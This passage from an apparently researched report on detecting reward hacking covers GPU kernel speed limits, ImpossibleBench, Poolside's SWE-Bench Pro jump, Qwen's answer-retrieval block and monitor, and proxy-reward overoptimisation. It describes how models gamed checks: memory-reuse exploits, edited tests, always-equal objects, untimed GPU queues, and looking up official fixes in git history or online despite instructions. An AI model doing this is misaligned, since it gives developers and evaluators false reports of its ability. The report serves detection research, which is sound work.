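In 1997 Robert Feldt used artificial evolution to design controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the controller varies the pressure on the drums. Controllers scored well if they stopped the aircraft with little stress on the airframe, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

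He could find no mistake in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator, where numbers too large for the computer's memory rolled over to zero. Some controllers produced so much force during landing that the simulator recorded no force and therefore no stress, though on a real ship they would have torn the aircraft apart.

The scores did not exceed the scale's maximum, so checking them alone would have found nothing, but the recorded force was lower than physically possible. To stop an aircraft of mass *m* and speed *v* within a distance *d*, the brakes must absorb its kinetic energy, which takes an average force of at least *mv*²/2*d*, ignoring air resistance and engine thrust. For a 20-tonne aircraft landing at 60 metres per second and stopping in 100 metres, that is 360,000 newtons. If a simulated aircraft comes to rest with a recorded force of zero, there is a fault. Feldt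 noticed the fault by judging that success had come too easily, but software could check every rollout against the force limit.

Such limits help only when somebody thinks to check the right quantity. Karl Sims's simulated swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts. The simulator calculated motion in time steps, and fast movements made its errors accumulate, which gave the swimmers extra energy. William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

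### GPU programs faster than the hardware

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and a kernel is a program that runs on it. Several groups now use language models to write faster kernels. Speed is a convenient reward because it is easy to measure and, unlike most rewards, has an upper limit that researchers can calculate from the chip's specifications.

On 20 February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels for 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that 186 of the new kernels were at least as fast as the standard code, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times, and that a few operations ran at least 50 times as fast. Outsiders soon objected. The GPU programmer Tri Dao reportedly put some results at about 30 times the theoretical maximum, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) relayed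 another user's discovery that the system had found a way around the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this within days, in a statement quoted by *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

Sakana called the fault a memory exploit. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) explains how a common one works. The evaluation program first runs trusted reference code, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel then requests a block of memory for its own answer and may receive the same block. If it writes nothing there, the checker still finds the correct answer, and the kernel appears to have computed it in almost no time. The fix is to keep the block reserved until the check is over, so that the kernel cannot receive it.

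A hardware limit can reveal such a kernel without anyone reading its code. The chip must perform the calculation and also move the data, so:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates the shortest possible time for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 chip. The multiplication needs about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit. A kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds has not done the full calculation. If the standard code takes 0.2 milliseconds, a kernel that does the full calculation can be at most about 1.4 times faster.

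The speed-up alone is a much weaker signal, because it also depends on how slow the standard code was. Multiplying a matrix of this size by a diagonal matrix (one that is zero everywhere off the diagonal) takes 17 million multiplications, but code that treats the diagonal matrix as a full one performs 137 billion operations, so a huge speed-up over that code could be legitimate. On the 235 kernel tasks in Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between a kernel's speed-up and its distance from the hardware limit.

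Lin and colleagues calculate the limit automatically for every task. When a kernel appears to beat it, they review both the kernel and the limit, because either could be wrong. Their software derives the limit from the size of the input and ignores its contents, so a kernel that takes advantage of repeated values could legitimately beat it. The limit also assumes a certain number of operations, but methods known since 1969 can multiply large matrices with fewer multiplications than the standard method. One round of the best-known method saves an eighth of them. The limit also depends on numerical precision. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) recalculated its limits for 16-bit arithmetic, which some kernels used in place of slower, more precise arithmetic. To allow for measurement error, it flags a kernel only if the measured time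 is more than 10 percent below the limit.

With these precautions, a time below the limit is close to proof that something is wrong, but many exploits never produce a time that low. Suppose the standard code takes 1 millisecond and an exploit makes a kernel appear to take 0.3. The kernel is credited with a threefold speed-up, yet its time is still well above the limit of 0.138 milliseconds. *Kevin* (2025) reports an extreme case from reinforcement learning, in which the model sometimes copied the reference code instead of writing a kernel and received the reward for a correct answer at exactly the standard speed.

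Exploits can be widespread before anyone identifies them. In the first training procedure of *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 generated programs moved their work to a second GPU queue that the timer did not measure, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) traced some implausibly large gains to kernels that computed the answer once and returned a stored copy in later timed repetitions. Lin and colleagues combined the hardware limit with other checks, including a language model that read the code, and flagged 14.5 percent of their agents' submissions as reward hacking. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another family of chips, gives credit for speed only if it can observe the submitted kernel running on the chip.

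Sakana's own follow-up shows how much exploits and flawed tasks can inflate an average. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13×. The average fell to 1.49× when they excluded the tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels on the flawed tasks had apparent speed-ups of 50× to 120×. An average of 3.13× would not have looked impossible, so the limit on possible speed-up has to be applied to each kernel separately.

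### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Most software tasks have no physical limit to calculate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) instead alters programming tasks so that the highest honest score is zero. It changes each task's tests to contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification must then fail, so a pass reveals an exploit.

One task from Zhong and colleagues is to count the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, the only such integers divisible by 3 are 12 and 18, so the correct answer is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. They call this a one-off change. The other version of each task, which they call conflicting, keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different result for the same input, so no ordinary program can pass both.

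The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations for two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench supplied 103 short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench supplied 349 repairs to real multi-file software projects. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that the altered tests rejected both the known correct repair and an empty one. This check eliminated 8.8 percent of the one-off changes and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They could not run it on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

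The models could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to change them and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 percent. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles, so a low rate on one set of tasks is little evidence of a low rate on another.

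The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one case GPT-5 had to return a single value that equalled two different pieces of text, so it wrote an object that compared as equal to any text. Other programs checked for the test's exact input, or counted the test's calls and changed their answer on the second one.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects:

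- **Instructions.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles, GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85 percent under looser wording. The strict wording brought GPT-5 down to 1 percent and o3 to 33 percent.
- **A way out.** When models could flag a faulty task for a human and quit, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
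- **Hidden tests.** Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

The loosest instructions were contradictory, telling the model both to follow the specification and to pass all tests. A pass under them still counts as an exploit by this report's definition, though one could object that a model obeying the second instruction isn't cheating. It also counts as cheating according to NIST, the US standards agency, which defines cheating in evaluations by the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood.

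A stronger objection is that some passes may not be exploits. A few models passed even when they could not see the tests, and Zhong and colleagues think most of these had written unusually flexible programs that happened to cover the unexpected case. Specifications in real software are also sometimes vague enough for a model to misread them in a way that passes the test. The false alarm rate therefore seems small but not zero, and it is least certain for the unchecked LiveCodeBench puzzles.

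Researchers can also use known exploits to test other detectors. Zhong and colleagues had language models read the transcripts of passing attempts. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the exploits on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench, where some of the monitored models had justified their code as necessary for backward compatibility.

Later results come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable with these rates. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects several. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one benchmark. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on its set of software tasks. It is still unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, except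 among Claude models. A report by the coding company Cursor found the same general pattern, but with GPT models as the exception. A third study, SpecBench, found less reward hacking in more capable models.

These studies tested finished models, but a developer could also run the impossible tasks at intervals during training and plot the pass rate, which should stay at zero. If a model had a 1 percent chance of exploiting each of 349 such tasks, the developer would have about a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one pass. The tasks would have to be kept out of training, because rewarding passes on them would teach the behaviour they are meant to reveal.

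### Why pass-or-fail rewards hide exploits

With pass-or-fail grading, an exploit earns the same reward as a correct program. No rollout can exceed the maximum, and if every rollout in a run reaches it, the system appears to have mastered the task.

Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system working on faulty sorting software. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so the system got full marks by making the software return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared, although the programs were plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the grader gave full marks to that program and all the others. Because one program's exploit raised the reward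 of programs that did not contain it, the average reward no longer showed how common the exploit was.

The same problem affects the scores of current models. According to Rogero, in June 2026 Cursor had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, another set of software repair tasks. The reviewer judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution rather than derived one. If a model passes 60 percent of its tasks but retrieves the solution in 63 percent of those cases, it has derived solutions to only 22 percent of all its tasks, which the score alone doesn't show.

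Developers can restore a ceiling on honest scores by including tasks that have no honest solution. If 5 tasks in a set of 100 are impossible, the highest honest score is 95, and a score of 97 proves at least two exploits. But a model could exploit all five impossible tasks and still score only 70 in total. The pass rate on those five tasks alone would reveal the exploits.

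## Case reports: sudden gains while training language models

In May 2026, a model in training at the coding company Poolside gained so much on a software repair benchmark over one weekend that it would have topped the public leaderboard. The score was well below 100 percent, and nobody could calculate the highest score possible without an exploit. The developers suspected one because the model had made no similar gain on other benchmarks.

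### A weekend gain at Poolside

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run for Poolside's model Laguna M.1. On a Monday morning, staff found that the run had "leapt 20%" on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64 percent. Its score before the weekend had been about 44 percent if this means 20 percentage points, or about 53 percent if it means a fifth. Either gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because a score based on 731 attempts, the number in Cursor's audit of the same benchmark, has a standard error of less than 2 points.

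The jump appeared in a benchmark score, which developers usually treat as a held-out measure. But a benchmark's files and grader can be as faulty as the ones used in training.

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. The agent receives a copy of the project from before the fix and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. The copy comes with its Git history, a record of the project's saved versions, which still contained later versions, including the official fix. In a transcript that Adams and colleagues published, the agent retrieved the fix with three commands. It searched the whole history for a keyword, listed the files that the most promising version had changed, and printed the full change. Someone had reported this flaw in SWE-Bench Pro the year before.

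Poolside deleted the later versions, but when its staff reviewed more transcripts, they found agents trying other routes to the answers. Agents tried to download the repaired project from GitHub, the site that hosts it. Poolside experimented with blocking GitHub, but this was difficult because the evaluation software used the site to install components and because programmers have good reasons to read other projects' code there. Agents also looked for existing solutions in web archives, on another hosting site and in software package registries. Some of these attempts failed, including two of the post's examples.

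One case was ambiguous even with the transcript. In a task to reconstruct a graphics program, the agent found a similar program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because relating a problem to one already solved is an important engineering skill.

Poolside also added an instruction prohibiting copying solutions from the internet or the project's history. In early tests, this reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it, so unclear instructions were at most part of the cause.

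Adams and colleagues describe only one jump. It led them to the first exploit, but they found the other routes by reading transcripts.

### Why the other benchmarks mattered

If Laguna M.1 had become much better at repairing software, it should also have solved more tasks in other software benchmarks. Copying a stored repair helps only where somebody has left one. Flat scores elsewhere are therefore more likely after an exploit than after an honest gain, and Bayes' rule shows how much they should change a developer's opinion:

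odds of an exploit after the comparison = odds before it × (chance of flat scores given an exploit / chance of flat scores given an honest gain)

Suppose the developer thinks an exploit and an honest gain are equally likely before checking other scores. If those scores would stay flat after 60 percent of exploits but only 5 percent of honest gains, then finding them flat raises the odds of an exploit to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. The 60 and 5 percent figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

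The comparison won't reveal an exploit if the other benchmarks have the same flaw. Poolside also found future repairs in the history of Multi-SWE-bench, and some traces of them in SWE-bench Multilingual. An agent that had learned to search the history could have improved on all three benchmarks, which would have looked like a general gain in skill. A good comparison benchmark tests the same skill but takes its tasks from a different source.

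A genuine gain in a narrow skill can be mistaken for an exploit. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the model that suddenly learned to solve factory puzzles might have shown no progress on an ordinary coding test. A change in settings can also cause a jump. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the performance of the model R1-Zero jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer. Checking the log of such changes takes almost no effort and should come before any search for an exploit.

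A more direct test is to run the same benchmark without access to the answers. Jain, who carried out Cursor's audit, did this for SWE-bench Pro by sealing the project history and restricting internet access. The score of Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web. Opus's 73 percent suggests that Poolside's 64 percent could be reached without cheating, so the leaderboard position alone was weak evidence of an exploit.

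Jain's figures also show how much a score can understate how common an exploit is. The 63 percent of successes that the audit attributed to retrieval would be about 55 of Opus's 87 points, yet sealing off the answers lowered its score by only 14 points. Opus could apparently have worked out about three quarters of the repairs that it looked up. In the simple model of the reward curve, *p* was large and *Δ* was small. The agent at Poolside may likewise have been copying repairs in many more attempts than its 20 percent gain suggests.

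### Training with and without a block

Poolside had no second run to show how the score would have developed without the exploit. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes this comparison for another coding model. It plots the score on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of repair tasks, over the course of training, with and without a block on retrieving answers.

Even in the run without the block, the developers had removed future versions from the Git history and deleted the project's link to its online copy. As the model became more capable, it learned to get around these measures by restoring the link, downloading a fresh copy of the project, or fetching the history with general-purpose web tools. Cutting off the network entirely was not practical, because agents need it to install software and read documentation.

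The block refuses any command that contains both a code repository's address and the name of a network tool such as git, curl or wget, and sends the agent a message that the action is prohibited. The developers then inspected rollouts by hand and found that the block had effectively eliminated the exploits.

The score rose in both runs, and as far as the inspection could tell, the agent in the blocked run was not retrieving answers. In that run, the average number of turns per task (a turn is one action by the agent and the response to it) increased from 50 to 130, which the Qwen team interprets as a new ability to work on long problems.

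The rise in the unblocked run's curve reflects both this kind of learning and the growing use of retrieved answers, and it does not show how much each contributed. The number of turns would not distinguish them either, because an agent takes more turns whether it is testing its repairs carefully or searching the internet for the official solution.

The difference between the two curves is more informative than either alone, but it requires a second training run. It is also only an estimate of the exploit's effect, because runs differ by chance and the block itself changes what the agent learns by using up a turn with every refused command.

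The claim that the blocked run was clean depends on the inspection, because the rule has obvious gaps. One of Poolside's agents tried to get existing code by downloading a release of the package from a registry. That command contained no repository address, so Qwen's rule would not have blocked it.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later study by the Qwen team, quantifies the problem. During reinforcement learning of another model, Qwen-Turbo, a monitor examined each rollout's commands, network access and edits. If these matched a known pattern of looking up the answer, the training software reduced the reward. An automated reviewer regularly searched recent rollouts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list of patterns.

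The study counts a pass as clean if the attempt did not trigger the monitor. Adding the clean and flagged passes gives the ordinary pass rate, which is what a developer without a monitor would see:

| Benchmark | All passes, trained without monitor | Clean passes, trained without monitor | All passes, trained with monitor | Clean passes, trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
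| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

On every benchmark, the model trained without the monitor had the higher pass rate and the lower clean pass rate. A developer who compared only their ordinary pass rates would have picked the model that relied on shortcuts. During training, too, the ordinary pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes depended on shortcuts. Late in the unmonitored run, the clean pass rate fell sharply.

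These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of the monitor, because the same monitor shaped the training and determined which passes were clean. Training against it could teach a model to use shortcuts the monitor does not detect, and those passes would count as clean. The clean rate may also understate the ability of the unmonitored model, which, like Opus in Cursor's test, might have solved some of the tasks without looking up the answers.

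The Qwen team saw exploits increase as its model became more capable. *Kevin*, by contrast, reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, too weak to write working GPU programs, often copied the reference code. The *Kevin* team suggests that the copies were often the only answers in their group to receive any reward, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation gave them great weight. The team switched to a model with 32 billion parameters, which found a less obvious shortcut. It rewrote the simple operations and left the computationally heavy ones to the standard library. A developer therefore can't assume that exploits will appear only early or only late in training.

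### Counting suspicious commands

Once developers know how an exploit works, they can search the rollouts for it. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, plots how often certain phrases appeared in rollouts during reinforcement learning. One phrase was "git log --all", a command that lists saved versions from every branch of a project's history. Xiaomi presents the plot as evidence that a model trained on faulty task files tends to look up future fixes.

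The plot shows Qwen3-32B, which Xiaomi deliberately trained on uncleaned files. For MiMo-V2-Flash itself, Xiaomi cleaned the training files, and its repeated checks found no reward hacking. The plot therefore demonstrates a known flaw and doesn't show how anyone discovered it.

Command counts can show an exploit before the reward does, because they rise directly with how often it is used. Suppose a model passes 40 percent of its tasks, and looking up the repair guarantees a pass. If 1 percent of 512 rollouts do this, the average pass rate rises by 0.6 points, well below its standard error of 2.2 points. The number of rollouts containing the lookup command rises from zero to about five, which is easy to notice if legitimate rollouts never use it.

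Honest rollouts do use such commands, since programmers often consult a project's history to understand its code. The count also includes attempts that achieve nothing. After the Qwen team removed future versions from its training tasks, *The Verification Horizon* still reports searches of the project history in 21 percent of Qwen-Turbo's rollouts. These rollouts passed 57 percent of the time, against 60 percent for all rollouts. An alarm based on history searches would have gone off constantly, even though the searches no longer seemed to earn extra reward.

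Retrieving a finished solution from elsewhere was much rarer, at 4 percent of rollouts, but those rollouts passed 72 percent of the time. Even if retrieval caused the whole difference in pass rates, it raised the average by only about half a percentage point. A developer who watched the reward or counted only history searches would have missed it.

### Rising reward and falling coding scores at DeepSeek

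In the coding cases so far, the reward came from running tests. DeepSeek encountered a related problem when training its R1 model with a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. The reward model was supposed to measure helpfulness, and the developers trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared. To guard against known biases, they had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall.

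*DeepSeek-R1* plots a training run in which a reward model's score trended upwards while the language model's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, declined. The gap between the two curves was the warning sign of what the report calls reward hacking.

It is less certain that an exploit caused the gap. A helpfulness reward is not meant to measure skill at competitive programming, and training on one goal can damage an unrelated ability. In DeepSeek's own report, for example, a reward for reasoning in a single language slightly reduced a smaller model's coding performance, but DeepSeek used it anyway because it made the reasoning easier to read. To show that the helpfulness reward was flawed, the developers would need people to judge the answers it scored highest. The published curves show only that the reward rose while an important ability declined.

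In response, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training. For reasoning tasks, it calculated rewards with fixed rules, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one, partly because it had found neural reward models susceptible to hacking in large-scale training.

In a case Rogero recounts, OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures. Training reinforced the habit of mentioning them, and OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train further models, which also wrote about goblins. The answers showed what the reward model had overvalued, which the Codeforces curve could not show.

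### What the published cases leave out

Developers publish only the exploits they notice, which can make a signal look much more reliable than it is. Suppose 20 out of 100 exploits cause a visible jump in the training curve, and developers notice and publish half of those but only 5 percent of the other 80. The public record would then contain 14 exploits, 10 of them with a jump. A reader would conclude that jumps reveal 71 percent of exploits, when the true figure is 20 percent.

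False alarms are even less likely to appear in the record. If Poolside had traced its weekend gain to better programming, Adams and colleagues would have had no reason to write a post about benchmark hacking. A company's blog could look the same whether most of the jumps it investigated were exploits or genuine gains. Genuine gains do get published, but as progress or as a training detail, like the jump at step 8,200 of DeepSeek's run.

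Missed exploits become known only when something else exposes them. According to OpenAI, its models misused an internal software system for about eight weeks in 2026. Staff saw partial signs, but the company did not recognise the full compromise until the system crashed. Other exploits are too rare to change a score noticeably. Rogero cites an investigation in which Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answers to a web-search benchmark in 18 runs and succeeded in two. On most benchmarks, two extra correct answers would be indistinguishable from random variation.

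Runs without an exploit are also under-reported. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is a rare exception. The researchers wanted to study models that learn to exploit flawed coding tests, so they varied the training method, the mixture of flaws and the settings. The models learned to exploit the tests very slowly or not at all unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. A reader of only the Poolside, Qwen and Xiaomi reports would probably expect flawed tests to produce exploits much more reliably.

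The cases also provide less evidence about jumps than their number suggests. Poolside's is the only one in which a jump clearly revealed an exploit. Xiaomi knew about the flaw before it made its plot, and DeepSeek's evidence was a gradual divergence. Qwen's two curves show that the score can rise with or without the exploit, but not whether anyone would have raised an alarm.

An audit like Jain's avoids part of the selection problem because it examines successful attempts whether or not the score looked suspicious. It can therefore estimate how common an exploit is in a finished model, but not how often a warning during training would have caught it.

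## Experiments comparing the training reward with a held-out measure

Experimenters can avoid the selection bias of case reports by choosing two scores before training starts, using one as the reward and recording the other in every run. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic comparison of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

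Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine proxy rewards and scored them on a "true" reward, which they had also written. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Simulator | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short commutes, smooth driving | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
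| Road traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Same | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Same | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Balance of health, economy and political cost | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Progress with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
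| Riverraid (Atari game) | Game score | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Low cost of treatment | Measures health risk instead | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway and earned reward for the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain network size, agents stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never arrived. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition.

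The graphs plot these transitions against network size, and each point comes from a separate training run, so the transitions are not jumps in a training curve. The results give developers reason to be careful when reusing a reward with a larger model, but they don't show whether the reward rose suddenly within any run.

Three smaller experiments varied other factors. On Riverraid, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, but then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. In the traffic simulator, finer control of the car's acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy about the same. More infection testing in the pandemic simulator had a similar but weaker effect. In the last two experiments, the decline could not have been detected from the proxy reward alone.

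The comparison can also miss an exploit. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded survival without shooting, larger networks survived longer and also scored more points, so the two rewards rose together. But some agents had found a bug that let them survive indefinitely by halting the plane at the start of the level.

Whether there is a gap depends on what the experimenters call the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks gave the simulated patient more insulin and reduced the health risk. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the goal as low cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the price of about 4,200 units of insulin. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator but made health the goal and the cost of insulin the proxy.

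Laidlaw and colleagues also showed how much damage training on a proxy can do in the traffic simulator. Their starting policy, based on a model of human driving, had a true reward of −2,280. Training on the proxy lowered the median true reward over five seeds to −57,380, whereas training on the true reward raised it to −930. The proxy had looked reasonable before training because it correlated with the true reward as long as cars drove normally.

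### Comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one

Since the true reward is often unavailable outside a simulator, Pan and colleagues tested whether software could recognise a bad policy without it. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, gives a detector a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable, and a set of unknown policies to classify as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled each unknown policy by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and the team excluded ambiguous policies.

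The baseline detectors ignore reward and compare actions:

1. Run the unknown policy for 5 rollouts in the traffic simulator or 32 in the pandemic simulator.
2. At regular intervals, record the probabilities *P* that it assigns to the possible actions, and the probabilities *Q* that the trusted policy would assign in the same situation.
3. Calculate the distance between *P* and *Q*.
4. Use the mean of these distances, or their range from smallest to largest, as the anomaly score.

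The researchers tried two distances. The first is the Hellinger distance, which they define as half the sum of (√*P* − √*Q*)² over all actions. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the only actions are merging and waiting, and the trusted policy merges with probability 0.9 and the unknown policy with probability 0.1, the distance is 0.4. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences of *P* and *Q* from the midpoint between them. The KL divergence of *P* from *Q* is the average of ln(*P*/*Q*) over actions drawn from *P*.

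Each cell in the next table gives two scores, AUROC and F1. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing scores 50 percent. F1 is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), calculated at the alarm threshold that maximizes it. The last column gives the F1 of a detector that flags every policy.

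| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% / 0.824 | 81.0% / 0.824 | 76.2% / 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Traffic merge, speed measured in one place | 9 of 16 | 74.6% / 0.818 | 74.6% / 0.818 | 57.1% / 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Traffic merge, speed instead of commute | 7 of 23 | 52.7% / 0.583 | 55.4% / 0.646 | 71.4% / 0.842 | 0.467 |
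| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% / 0.900 | 88.9% / 0.900 | 74.1% / 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% / 0.706 | 59.5% / 0.750 | 88.1% / 0.923 | 0.632 |

No detector did well on every task. The range of the Hellinger distance was best on two tasks and worst on the other three. Five of the fifteen F1 scores are no better than flagging every policy, even though the threshold was chosen with the answers known. The samples are also very small. The first task has only 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so an AUROC of 81.0 percent means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly.

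The need for a trusted policy also limits the method. Pan and colleagues used small and medium-sized networks as trusted policies because those had performed reasonably without hacking. A developer training a system to do something new may have no such policy. Because the detectors measure how unusual a policy's actions are, a legitimate discovery such as AlphaGo's Move 37 could also trigger them.

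### A gap that opens without a jump

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gap between proxy and true reward for language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model rated higher. They then trained a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to score the answers.

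They measured how far training had moved the language model by the KL divergence between its current and starting policies. With *d* the square root of that divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

gold reward = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data and the starting policy scores zero. The gold reward peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup> and then declines. Larger proxy models had a smaller *β*, which makes the peak higher and later.

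Suppose *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.1. Gao and colleagues found no exact formula for the proxy reward, but it grew roughly in proportion to *d*, so let it be 0.35*d*. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so let *d* rise by 0.01 per step.

| Step | *d* | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
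| 200 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 740 | 7.4 | 2.59 | 0.74 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.50 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 4.20 | 0.62 | 3.58 |

The gap between the proxy and gold rewards grows by 0.0015 per step at step 100 and by 0.0040 per step at step 1,200, and neither curve jumps. The gold reward stays between 0.70 and 0.74 from about step 520 to step 990, while the proxy nearly doubles. A developer watching only the proxy would see steady progress, and one who waited for a clear fall in the gold reward would react hundreds of steps after its peak.

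This differs from the S-curve of a single exploit, probably because a reward model has many small errors and training exploits them all at once. Averaging over questions also smooths the result. In a related experiment, software generated many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept the one with the highest proxy score. From 10 answers it kept "A sponge", but from 100 it kept a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score.

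Other work supports the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the attainable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. More comparisons therefore delay the point at which further training stops helping, but a long delay requires many more of them.

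Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, whereas in Pan's simulators larger networks often did worse on the held-out measure. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, which is too few to show whether larger models overoptimise more. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the smooth law may not hold for models that can.

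### Three judges from other companies

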